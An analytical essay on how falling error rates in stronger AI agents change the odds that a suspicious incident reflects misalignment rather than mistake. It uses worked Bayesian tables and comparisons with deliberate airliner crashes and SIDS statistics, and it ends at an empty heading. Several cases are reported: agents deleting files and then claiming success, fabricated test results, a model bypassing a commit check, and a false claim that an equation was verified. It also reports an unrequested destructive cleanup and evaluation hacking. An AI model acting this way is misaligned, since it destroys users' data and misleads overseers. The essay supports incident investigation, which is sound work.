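# How Falling Error Rates in Stronger AI Models Change the Reading of a Suspicious Incident

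## Incidents, explanations and prior odds

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools, often with little supervision. A suggestive incident is an event whose record looks like deliberate misbehaviour by an AI but could have another cause. For example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder but keep the file results.csv, and the agent deletes the file and then reports that the cleanup went well. The agent may have ignored the user and hidden the fact, or it may never have noticed what it had done. Investigators have to weigh the possible causes, and how likely a mistake is depends on how often the agent makes mistakes of that kind. That rate changes as models get stronger and take on longer work.

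Real cases come close to the example. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. In one, the agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Among the reports of harm or a demonstrated attack that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. Zhong and colleagues describe the last group as lying, but they relied on public reports, and a false statement alone is not enough to establish whether the agent believed it.

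### What could have happened

The simplest explanation is an ordinary error, or capability failure: the agent broke the instruction without realising it, because it lacked skill, knowledge or judgement. One agent in the collection tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. On a command line the tilde also stands for the user's home directory, and the agent deleted that instead. In the case TechRadar reported in *'I broke something'*, a developer told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The agent later cleared out a folder containing 614 links to other folders, followed the links, and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It told the developer straight away. If it had reported success, this would have been a look-alike error, meaning an ordinary error whose visible record resembles a misaligned action.

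A misaligned action is one that the model took knowing it went against what its user or developer intended. The agent in the example would have had the instruction in view, understood it, and deleted the file anyway.

A person may also have misused the agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses "misuse" only for cases where a user instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Outsiders can get a similar result by prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or project file that the agent will read. Zhong and colleagues found prompt injection in 21 reports. In simulations of agents, Anthropic (2026) likewise separates harmful compliance, where the model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it pursues a motivation of its own.

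An incident can also stem from a fault in the harness, the software that carries out a model's commands. Some harnesses shorten a long session to save space and lose the user's instruction in the process, which happened in 28 of the reports. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a less clear-cut case. The harness flagged a script as risky and automatically switched to a weaker model, which tested the script's safeguards correctly but then reused the test's variable name in the cleanup step and wiped the home directory. The stronger model might have caught the name clash.

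As that case suggests, the explanations overlap. Zhong and colleagues name the model as a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105, which adds up to 491 across only 290 reports. To assign odds, we need explanations that exclude each other. We can often establish from logs what a person typed and what the harness did. That leaves the question of whether the model knew, when it deleted the file, that this went against what the user wanted.

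### What the model knew

Shah and colleagues use the same test to tell misalignment from mistakes. A system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and it makes a mistake when it does not know that its output will lead to harm the developer did not intend. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, applies the distinction to single bad actions and replaces the developer's intent with the user's. The distinction matters in practice because the two cases need different remedies. If an agent deleted oversight code out of confusion, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but an agent that meant to subvert oversight would find a way around the filter.

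The word "know" is important here, and Shah and colleagues deliberately define it broadly. For them, a system "knows" the reason for its behaviour if the reason lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. The model need not be able to put the reason into words. It is enough that a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could detect it. If a model tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the model, is at a funeral, they count that as a mistake, because the reason lies outside the system and its training.

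This wide sense suits a developer deciding what to fix in training. It is too wide for judging one incident, because almost any bad habit a model learned in training would count as knowledge. It is more useful to ask whether the model recognised, when it made the deletion, that it was going against the user's wish.

Even a deliberate shortcut may not be strong evidence of misalignment. The forensics post describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, was told to commit a small change to a code library, but an automatic check blocked the commit because of many older errors. In 13% of runs the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. It did so less often as the investigators reduced the number of errors, and when they asked about the situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, so it had not misunderstood the task. But when they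 let it choose the scope of a later review, it did not favour the narrow scope that would have hidden the shortcut. They concluded that the model was lazy and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they acknowledged that it might have recognised the test or simply been unwilling to cover up. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper based on six similar test environments, qualifies its conclusion about the same model for similar reasons.

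Public records of real incidents rarely include the model's reasoning. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) covers investor Matt Shumer's report in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his home directory. The entry gives the command that deleted the files and the variable that the agent got wrong, $HOME, which holds the location of that directory, but nothing about the model's reasoning. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that a handful of such deletions mostly occurred with full access switched on and no sandbox, when the model tried to redefine $HOME for temporary files and made "an honest mistake". This convincingly explains how the files were deleted, but "honest" is a further claim about what the model knew, and the settings support it only indirectly.

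### Fabrication and flattery

Writers disagree most about the line between incompetence and misalignment when a model makes up results. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, classifies "hallucinations", the confident false statements of language models, as misalignment. Training rewards guessing, since some guesses are right, but doesn't reward "I don't know". The model can produce those words, so on this view the fault lies in what it learned to aim for. The essay treats flattery the same way, since human raters prefer answers that agree with them and models learn to agree. It extends the argument to many file deletions, arguing that the agent was capable of leaving the files alone.

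*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, by contrast, classes hallucinations as ordinary errors and failures of reliability. It reserves the more serious label, strategic misalignment, for models that exploit a loophole, conceal information or do harm because this serves an objective. A commenter on the essay similarly objected that if every departure from ideal behaviour is an alignment problem, so is every software bug, and the term no longer distinguishes machines that act as if they were hostile.

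The essay tests whether the model could have done better, but the distinction between misalignment and mistake depends on whether it realised what it was doing. Someone who forgets to lock a door could have locked it, but didn't realise they were leaving it unlocked. The essay even grants that a coding agent may not understand "I don't want you to delete these files", and an agent that does not understand the wish cannot knowingly defy it. On flattery, however, Shah and colleagues' definition supports the essay, because their wide sense of "know" makes a learned bias towards the user's opinion count as misalignment.

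A single case of fabrication can be misalignment, an ordinary error or something in between. In one fairly clear case, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified. OpenAI's monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, judged that the model knew this was untrue. If the monitor was right, the action was misaligned. An invented citation may be an ordinary error if there is no such evidence that the model knew it was false. Apparent-success-seeking, the forensics post's term for a model working towards looking successful, falls in between. The post allows that a single run may not show whether this is misalignment or lack of capability, and that the question may not even have a definite answer. It proposes watching whether the behaviour varies with the difficulty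 of the task or the amount of oversight.

An error rate taken from a system card depends on how the developer classified incidents. OpenAI's system card has a section on "accidental" destruction of data and another on hallucinations, but its alignment chapter also covers fabricated facts, overstated success and careless deletion. In one case there, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, picked three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on those. OpenAI classifies this as misaligned behaviour, which in coding work it attributes to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. Someone else could call it bad judgement and count it as an error.

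### From rates to odds

A base rate is how often something happens in a stated class of cases, called the reference class, before anyone considers the details of the present case. For example, OpenAI estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. The deletion of results.csv belongs to several reference classes: tasks done by this model, cleanup tasks, and tasks on the same deployment surface. A deployment surface is the setting in which a model runs, such as a chat product, an internal coding agent or a security evaluation.

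Calculating an incident rate also requires a measure of exposure, the amount of work over which incidents could have occurred, counted in tasks, hours or transcripts. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered, 97 concern the coding agent Claude Code and 28 concern Copilot. These counts do not show that Claude Code has a higher incident rate, because the reports do not include how much work people gave to each.

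Prior odds are the ratio of the probability of one explanation to that of another before considering the evidence in the case, and posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

Whole numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that users hand an agent 100,000 tasks in which they tell it to keep a certain file. In 100 of them the agent deletes the file through ordinary error, and in 5 it deletes the file knowing that it should not. The evidence in the present case is the report that all went well. Agents that have not noticed their error will often send such a report, say in 60 of the 100 cases. Agents that acted knowingly send it in 4 of the 5. (The figures are invented.)

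| Out of 100,000 tasks | Ordinary error | Misaligned action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the file | 100 | 5 |
| The agent deletes the file and reports success | 60 | 4 |

The prior odds of misaligned action to ordinary error are 5 to 100, or 1 to 20. A false report is 80% likely after misaligned action and 60% likely after ordinary error, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so the report changes the odds to 4 to 60, or 1 to 15. The probability that the agent acted knowingly rises from about 5% to about 6%. The false report is weak evidence, even though it looks damning, because an agent that noticed nothing would often write it too. A line in the agent's reasoning just before the deletion, acknowledging that the file had to stay, would be much stronger evidence.

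The dispute over definitions can change the prior odds in the same table. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors were careless deletions, in which the agent skipped a check because training had rewarded it for finishing quickly. A writer who counts learned carelessness as misalignment would reclassify those 30 errors as misalignment. The prior odds would then be 35 to 70, or 1 to 2, which is ten times higher than before, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

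Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information and expect more capable systems to make fewer of them. If the table's figure for ordinary errors (60) falls and its figure for misalignment (4) does not, the posterior odds of misalignment after the same false report rise. But a more capable model still cannot recover an instruction that the harness has dropped, and the figure for misalignment may also fall.

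An investigator also has to choose which class of cases the error rate should come from. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in simulations of two settings. In ChatGPT conversations, the newer model misrepresented its completed work about 30% less often. In coding work inside the company, it more often took actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object. The starting estimate for a GPT-5.6 Sol incident therefore depends on which of these records the investigator uses.

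## How a falling error rate changes the odds

An investigator who has chosen a record to work from needs four numbers from it. Two are rates: how often the model takes misaligned actions and how often it makes ordinary errors. The other two are shares: the fraction of the misaligned actions, and the fraction of the errors, that would leave a record like the one under investigation. The odds that the incident was a misaligned action are then:

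(rate of misaligned actions × share that look like this) ÷ (rate of errors × share that look like this)

This is the same calculation as in the results.csv example. The ratio of the two rates is the prior odds, and the ratio of the two shares is the likelihood ratio. Here the numerator is the number of misaligned actions that look like the incident, and the denominator is the number of errors that look like it.

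The denominator of the odds should include only errors that look like misconduct. Most of an agent's errors, such as calling a function that does not exist or getting a date format wrong, raise no suspicion. If a new version eliminates only these errors, its overall error rate may drop by half while the odds for a deleted results.csv stay the same.

"Looks like this" also needs a fixed description, such as "the agent deleted a file the user wanted kept, then reported success". A looser description, such as "the agent deleted something", covers many more errors and makes misalignment seem less likely. A tighter one might also require reasoning in which the agent acknowledged the instruction, which very few errors would include. The tightest description that still leaves enough cases to count uses the most evidence. Looser descriptions are still valid, but it is a mistake to use different descriptions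 for the two halves of the fraction, for instance by counting every accidental deletion but only those misaligned deletions that came with a false report.

### Worked numbers

The figures in this example are invented. An older model makes 200 errors in every 10,000 tasks, and 1% of them, or 2, look like the incident. It also takes one misaligned action in every 20,000 tasks, or 0.5 per 10,000, and 80% of those, or 0.4, look like the incident. The odds that such an incident came from misalignment rather than error are therefore 0.4 to 2, or 1 to 5, which is a probability of about 17% (0.4 out of 2.4).

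The prior odds in this example are only 1 to 400, and the likelihood ratio is 80. In the results.csv example the ratio was about 1.3, because we started from cases in which the agent had already deleted the file, and the false report was the only evidence left to weigh. Here we start from errors of every kind, so the ratio has to reflect everything that distinguishes the incident from an error like a wrong date format.

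| Per 10,000 tasks | Look-alike errors | Look-alike misaligned actions | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 | 0.4 | 17% |
| Errors fall tenfold | 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Errors and misaligned actions both fall tenfold | 0.2 | 0.04 | 17% |
| Errors fall tenfold, but 5% of them are look-alikes | 1 | 0.4 | 29% |

In the second row, a successor makes a tenth as many errors and is otherwise the same. The probability of misalignment rises to 67%. Even if the logs of an incident were identical to the older model's, they would support a different conclusion, because the mistakes that used to explain such logs have become rare.

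If training also makes misaligned actions ten times rarer, as in the third row, the probability goes back to 17%. To tell whether an incident has become more suspicious, someone therefore needs to know how much the rates of both mistakes and misaligned actions have changed.

The last row keeps the lower error rate and the original rate of misaligned actions, but more of the remaining errors are look-alikes, as could happen if the crude slips disappear first. The errors left might resemble OpenAI's case of the three wrongly chosen virtual machines, where a bad judgement was followed by competent work. That looks more like intent than a mistyped command does. With 5% of errors now look-alikes, the probability is 29%, well short of 67%. At 10%, the increase in look-alikes would cancel the effect of the falling error rate.

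The share of misaligned actions that leave a record like this one can also change. Suppose the successor makes a tenth as many errors but hides its misaligned actions better, so that only 20% of them leave such a record, down from 80%. The number that do falls to 0.1, and the probability that a given incident is misaligned is 33%. That is half the figure in the second row, although the model misbehaves just as often.

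Nobody knows the rate of misaligned actions to within a factor of two. If the true rate were a fifth of the one assumed, the probability that a suspicious incident was a misaligned action would be 4% for the older model and 29% for the successor with fewer errors. If it were five times as high, the figures would be 50% and 91%. The probability is therefore very uncertain, but whatever the starting point, a tenfold fall in look-alike errors multiplies the odds by ten if the rate of look-alike misaligned actions stays the same.

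### Causes that a better model does not remove

The formula compares two explanations, but an incident can also occur because the harness lost an instruction or an outsider planted one. Neither cause depends much on the model's skill. Suppose such bugs and misuse produce 0.2 incidents that look like this in every 10,000 tasks, whichever model is running.

Counting bugs and misuse changes little for the older model. It now has 2.6 suggestive incidents, 0.4 of them caused by misalignment, and the probability of misalignment drops from 17% to 15%. For the successor with a tenth of the errors, the probability drops from 67% to 50%, since bugs and misuse are as common as the look-alike errors. Even for a model that made no errors, the probability would not exceed 67%, because bugs and misuse would still cause 0.2 of every 0.6 suggestive incidents.

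A falling error rate also affects what an investigator should check. Bugs and misuse explain about 8% of the older model's suggestive incidents and 25% of the successor's. If the investigator can use the logs to rule them out, the probability of misalignment rises from 15.4% to 16.7% for the older model and by about seventeen percentage points for the successor. An investigator with limited time could reasonably skip that check for a model that makes many mistakes, but it may be the most useful thing to do for a model that makes few.

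A fixed background also means that reducing errors and misaligned actions by the same factor no longer leaves the probability of misalignment unchanged. If both fall tenfold while the background stays at 0.2, that probability drops from 15% to 9%. The rate of harness faults can change too, because developers repair them and agents that work for longer give them more chances to occur. Zhong and colleagues named the harness as a cause more often than the model, so it would be unwise to set their rate at zero.

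### When the odds rise

Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions, which makes it easier to follow several changes at once. Between two models,

change in log odds = change in log (look-alike misaligned actions) − change in log (look-alike errors)

So the log odds rise only if look-alike errors fall faster than look-alike misaligned actions. In the last row of the table, using base-10 logarithms, the tenfold fall in errors adds 1 to the log odds, and the fivefold rise in the look-alike share subtracts about 0.7. The net increase of about 0.3 corresponds to a doubling of the odds, from 1:5 to 2:5.

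"Faster" here means by a larger factor. If look-alike errors fall from 2 to 1 and look-alike misaligned actions fall from 0.4 to 0.1, errors account for most of the drop in incidents. But errors have halved while misaligned actions have fallen to a quarter, so the odds of misalignment fall from 1:5 to 1:10.

Small differences in how fast the two rates fall compound over several generations of models. Suppose look-alike errors halve with each generation while look-alike misaligned actions fall by 20%. The odds of misalignment then grow by a factor of 1.6 per generation, and after three generations the probability rises from 17% to 45%. If misaligned actions instead fell by 60% per generation, the probability would drop to 9% over the same period. The actual rates may not follow either pattern and would need to be measured.

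Because bugs and misuse can also look suspicious, the comparison has to be with the combined rate of all innocent look-alikes. That rate falls more slowly than the model's own error rate, because part of it does not depend on the model's skill.

The odds do not depend on the unit of exposure, provided both rates use the same one, because the amount of work cancels out of the fraction. An agent that moves from ten-minute jobs to ten-hour jobs may make more errors per task and fewer per hour, but the odds are the same with either unit. Mixing units can make the odds wrong, for example when an error rate per task from one source is combined with a misbehaviour rate per conversation turn from another.

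### The share and the number

The probability in the table is the share of incidents like this that are misaligned. It does not measure how dangerous the model is. In 100,000 tasks, the older model produces 24 suggestive incidents through error or misalignment, 4 of them misaligned. Its successor, which makes fewer errors, produces 6, and 4 are misaligned. The share has quadrupled, but users encounter the same number of misaligned actions and far fewer accidents, so on balance they are better off.

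The number of misaligned actions can also change while the share stays the same. If errors and misaligned actions both fall tenfold, the share stays at 17%, but users encounter a tenth as many misaligned actions. If people give a model ten times as much work, the number of misaligned actions grows tenfold, again without changing the share.

Infant deaths in England and Wales followed the first pattern. Blair, Sidebotham and colleagues (2014) report in *Bed-Sharing in the Absence of Hazardous Circumstances* that deaths from sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) fell from around 1,600 in 1988 to around 250 in 2010. A campaign that began in 1991 and urged parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts greatly reduced deaths in cots. It had less effect on deaths of babies sleeping beside an adult, which came to make up 30–50% of the total. A doctor called to a SIDS death in 2010 therefore had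 more reason than in 1988 to expect that the baby had been sleeping beside an adult, but the higher percentage did not mean that sharing a bed had become more dangerous.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. An investigator working out what caused one incident needs the share. A company deciding whether to give the agent access to its files needs the number and some idea of how much damage each incident does.

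### Deliberate crashes of airliners

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that mistakes become much rarer while deliberate acts do not. Airliners are a real example of this. Deaths on Western-built jets fell from 5,005 in 2001 through 2010 to 1,858 in the following decade, according to Bloomberg figures that Insurance Journal published in 2022. Better equipment, more reliable aircraft and better training brought the total down.

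Bloomberg also counted crashes that pilots appear to have caused on purpose. Three happened in the second decade, killing 422 people. A LAM Mozambique jet went down in Namibia in 2013 with 33 people aboard, Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 (MH370) disappeared over the Indian Ocean in 2014 with 239, and a Germanwings flight hit a mountain in the French Alps in 2015 with 150. Accident statistics traditionally leave out intentional acts, but it is unclear whether the figure of 1,858 deaths does. If it excludes them, the deliberate share for the decade is 422 out of 2,280, or 19%. If it includes them, the share is 23%. Adding the 422 deaths to Bloomberg's separate count of 1,745 deaths from pilot error, mechanical failure and other causes between 2012 and 2021 also gives a share of 19%.

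For 2001–2010 the share is zero. Bloomberg counts four earlier deliberate crashes, with 389 deaths. These match the cases from 1982, 1994, 1997 and 1999 in a review by Butterworth (2023), a former director of aviation security operations at the US Federal Aviation Administration.

The deliberate share of deaths rose from zero to about a fifth, partly because flying became safer and partly because deliberate deaths increased. If pilots had deliberately killed 422 people in each decade, the fall in other deaths, by a factor of 2.7, would alone have raised the share from about 8% to 19%.

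Airlines also flew more, so deaths per flight fell more than total deaths did. Arvinte (2026), in *Cel mai mare pericol la zborul cu avionul*, cites a Wall Street Journal review in which flights rose 37% over two decades while deaths in commercial aviation fell 35% between 2005 and 2025. On those figures, deaths per flight roughly halved.

The trends in the two causes may have diverged because training and better instruments only help pilots who want to land safely. One security measure has even helped pilots who don't. Airlines fitted strong locks to cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, and both the Germanwings co-pilot and the LAM Mozambique captain locked a colleague out before the crash. AI developers, by contrast, can train the same model both to make fewer mistakes and to misbehave less.

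However, the evidence that the rate of deliberate crashes did not fall is weak. Excluding the China Eastern crash of 2022, Bloomberg lists seven deliberate crashes in the four decades from 1981: one in the first, three in the second, none in the third and three in the last. If the underlying rate had stayed at the average of 1.75 a decade, any given decade would still have about a one in six chance of no deliberate crashes and about a one in four chance of three or more. The figures do not show that deliberate crashes became more common, although Insurance Journal describes the deaths as moving upward. The rate could even have halved without these figures revealing it.

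The result also depends on what people count as deliberate. Bloomberg excludes terrorism, including the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Counting those would give the first decade a large deliberate share. *Key aircraft incidents that reshaped aviation safety rules since 9/11* (Lo Nostro, 2026) describes a flydubai flight whose co-pilot attacked the captain with an emergency axe. The plane lost 16,000 feet in 30 seconds before passengers and a stand-by crew brought it under control, and everyone survived. Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates call it a terrorist attack. The incident would appear in a count of pilots who turned on their own flight, but not in a count of crashes or deaths. In Butterworth's oldest case, a Japan Airlines captain plunged his plane into the water off Tokyo in 1982 and survived. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity, which makes the case hard to classify.

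Deliberate crashes tend to make up a larger share of deaths than of fatal accidents, because a pilot who means to destroy a full airliner usually kills everyone on board. Calder reports in *How safe was air travel in 2025?* that four fatal accidents killed 366 passengers and crew that year, 241 of them on Air India Flight 171. If that crash was deliberate, then deliberate acts caused a quarter of the year's fatal accidents and two-thirds of the deaths on board.

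An investigator at a crash site needs to know what share of crashes are deliberate, and over the long run that share is small. Butterworth found six deliberate crashes in more than a billion commercial flights over 40 years, or at most about one in 167 million. Calder puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in five million flights in 2024 and one in seven million in 2025. If pilots still crashed planes deliberately at the rate Butterworth found, those crashes would have made up about 3% of fatal accidents in 2024 and 4% in 2025. The share rises as flying gets safer, as the formula predicts, but from a much lower level than the death figures imply.

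The share is lower still if small aircraft are included. Smithsonian magazine's *Suicide by Airplane* describes work by Alpo Vuorio and colleagues, who found that 24 of 7,244 fatal accidents between 1993 and 2012, or 0.33%, were thought to have been caused deliberately by a crew member. They regard this as a minimum because intent is hard to prove without a note or a witness.

### Crashes whose cause is in dispute

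MH370 accounts for more than half of the 422 deliberate deaths, and no one has established who diverted it. Investigators thought someone had probably flown it off course on purpose, but in their final report in 2018 they could not say why it had turned or rule out a hijacker. If we count its 239 deaths as not deliberate, the deliberate share for 2011–2020 falls from 19% to 8%.

The evidence on China Eastern Flight 5735, which crashed in southern China in March 2022 and killed all 132 people aboard, has become stronger. In May 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board released data from the flight recorder, which it had read for the Chinese authorities. AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off* (2026) reports that the fuel switches for both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" at the same moment while the plane was cruising at 29,000 feet. A pilot has to pull each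 switch up before it will move. Neil Campbell, a former Australian air safety investigator, told Bloomberg that this looked like a "deliberate event", according to The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash*.

David Soucie, an aviation analyst, gave a further reason in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (Regan, 2026). The data contain no sign that anyone put the switches back, and pilots who had cut the fuel by mistake would have tried to restart the engines. Mistaken cutoffs with no attempt to recover should be very rare, so they add almost nothing to the denominator when we calculate the share of such incidents that were deliberate.

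The flight recorder stopped at about 26,000 feet, when the generators lost power, so it does not cover the rest of the dive. The voice recorder has a battery and probably kept running, as Hindustan Times' *China's 2022 plane crash detail brings lens back on fuel switch* notes, but the Chinese authorities have not released its contents or published a final report. A deliberate crash is now by far the most likely explanation, though it remains unofficial.

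Air India Flight 171 is harder to interpret. It crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Here too, both fuel switches moved to "cutoff", one second apart, but the pilots then tried to restore the fuel. Both engines had begun to restart when the plane crashed. Soucie's argument does not apply here, because we would expect an attempt to recover after a mistake, but also if one pilot had deliberately cut the fuel and the other was trying to save the aircraft. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut the fuel, and the other denies having done it.

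That exchange is consistent with either a deliberate act by one pilot or a fault that neither pilot caused. The Indian government told parliament in July 2026 that investigators had so far found no defect in the switches' locking mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). This removes one innocent explanation but leaves others. According to Mint's *Air India AI 171 crash*, the Federation of Indian Pilots wants the investigators to examine the aircraft's electrical systems and disputes their timings. In the preliminary report, an emergency turbine began to supply hydraulic power about four seconds after the fuel was interrupted, but the federation says simulator tests gave about 18 seconds.

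Later in 2026, the government told India's Supreme Court that the inquiry was in its final stage, as Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026) reports. The investigators had not yet publicly explained why the switches moved.

AirlineRatings' *800 Lives Lost* counts more than 2,500 deaths in airline crashes between 2014 and 2025. About 800 of those would be classed as deliberate if Air India 171 were included. That is close to a third of the total, compared with a little over a fifth without it. The Wall Street Journal's total, which Arvinte gives as at least 800 deaths since 2005, also includes crashes that US officials only suspect were deliberate. Local investigators have not endorsed that view for MH370, China Eastern or Air India.

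Reasoning from past incidents can also become circular. Analysts judge a crash to be deliberate partly because modern aircraft so rarely fail. If they then count that crash as deliberate when estimating the odds for the next one, they have counted the rarity of failures twice. The same could happen with AI incidents. Suppose a company decides that an ambiguous deletion was misaligned because "this model doesn't make mistakes like that", and records it that way. The next ambiguous deletion will look worse, even though the earlier judgement added no new evidence. A safer record would include only cases that investigators could settle from the logs, the model's reasoning or a controlled rerun, without relying on the prior.

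### When deaths change their label

A recorded error rate can also fall because people start calling the errors something else. SIDS rates are particularly prone to this because doctors give SIDS as the cause only when a thorough investigation has left a death unexplained. If doctors name other causes more often, the SIDS rate drops even if no fewer infants die. *Temporal trends in sudden infant death syndrome in Canada* (Gilbert, Fell and colleagues, 2012) cites an American analysis in which the SIDS rate fell by 16.6 deaths per 100,000 live births between 1995–98 and 1999–2001. Over the same years, deaths recorded as accidental suffocation or as having an ill-defined cause rose by 10.3 per 100,000. Relabelling could therefore account for up to about 62% of the apparent improvement.

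In Canada, though, most of the decline in SIDS was real. Gilbert and colleagues looked for the same shift there by checking whether the categories that might have absorbed the missing deaths had grown. They found that SIDS fell by 56% between 1991–95 and 2001–05, while the neighbouring categories barely changed. SIDS, accidental suffocation in bed and ill-defined causes together fell from 106 to 47 per 100,000 between 1991 and 2005.

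An AI developer's records could shift in the same way. Suppose the older model again produces 2 look-alike errors and 0.4 look-alike misaligned actions in every 10,000 tasks, alongside 0.2 incidents from bugs and misuse. The developer's reviewers then start to blame the harness for half of the errors, perhaps with good reason. Recorded look-alike errors fall from 2 to 1, and incidents from bugs and misuse rise from 0.2 to 1.2. Nothing has changed for users, and the probability of misalignment is still 15%. But an investigator who uses the new error rate with the old figure for bugs and misuse will get 25%. The investigator could catch the mistake by adding up all the innocent categories before and after the change, as Gilbert and colleagues did with causes of death.

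## Whether ordinary errors are falling on the work agents are given

Nobody keeps a register of agents' mistakes comparable to the official records of infant deaths that Gilbert and colleagues could use, so most of the evidence on how fast those mistakes are becoming rarer comes from tests. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which put the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.

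The later figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so the 27-fold gain is approximate. METR also has few long tasks to test with, although in January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 still ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

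### What counts as a failure

Kwa and colleagues gave agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured each task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it. A program scored every attempt, and an attempt failed if the result was not good enough, whatever had gone wrong. For each model, they fitted a curve of success against human time and found the task length at which the curve crossed 50%.

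Most such failures would not make anyone suspect misconduct. Kwa and colleagues sorted 63 failed attempts by cause. Of the 31 failures by an older GPT-4 model, 12 came from repeating actions that did not work and 8 from giving up too early. Of the 32 failures by OpenAI's later o1 model, only 2 came from repetition and 16 from giving up early. Nearly all the others came from poor planning, a badly chosen tool or faulty reasoning. If a log shows an agent trying the same broken command twenty times, an investigator will conclude that it was stuck. Giving up early looks worse if the agent also claimed to have finished, but a pass-or-fail score does not separate those cases from the rest.

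The scoring also misses errors in attempts that pass. Very few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, which METR itself lists as a difference from real work (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). An agent that deletes a file it should have left alone could still pass if the scoring program checks only the finished code. Passing attempts can also include misaligned actions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful runs on very long tasks.

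A longer time horizon shows that agents fail less often at tasks of a given length. It is only indirect evidence about how often they make ordinary errors that look deliberate, and that rate determines the odds that a suspicious incident was deliberate.

### Errors per task and errors per hour

People respond to better agents by giving them longer work, which can cancel the gain. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, provides a simple model for working out the combined effect. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and the chance of completing a task is

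2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing at any link means failing the whole.

| Horizon | Length of each task | Tasks that fail | Failed tasks per 1,000 hours of work |
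|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 29% | 586 |
| 27 hours | 30 minutes | 1.3% | 26 |
| 27 hours | 13.5 hours | 29% | 22 |

If users keep assigning half-hour tasks, the longer horizon cuts the failure rate from 29% to 1.3%. If they move on to 13.5-hour tasks, the rate returns to 29%. In the second case, someone who tracked only the share of failed tasks would see no progress, although the chance of failing in any given hour has fallen 27-fold. Under this model, the failure rate per task depends only on the ratio of task length t to horizon h, so it falls only if horizons grow faster than the length of the tasks people delegate.

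The right unit for an error rate depends on when the error could have happened. Some errors, such as a mistyped path, can occur at any point in the work, so the investigator should multiply their hourly rate by the length of the job. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file once in every 3,000 twenty-minute tasks, or once per 1,000 hours. The chance of a wrong deletion in a ten-hour job is then about 1 in 100, thirty times the chance in a twenty-minute task.

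Other errors can occur only at one step, such as the cleanup at the end. A longer job doesn't give the agent more chances to make them, so the rate per task is the right measure, and it stays at 1 in 3,000. If the logs record every deletion, errors per deletion would be a better measure than either rate.

Job length cancels out of the odds only if errors and misaligned actions both grow with it. Suppose accidental deletions build up hour by hour, but knowing ones happen mostly when the agent has to hand in its work. Moving from twenty-minute to ten-hour jobs would then make an accident thirty times more likely relative to misalignment, even if the model stayed the same.

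### Tests of the constant rate

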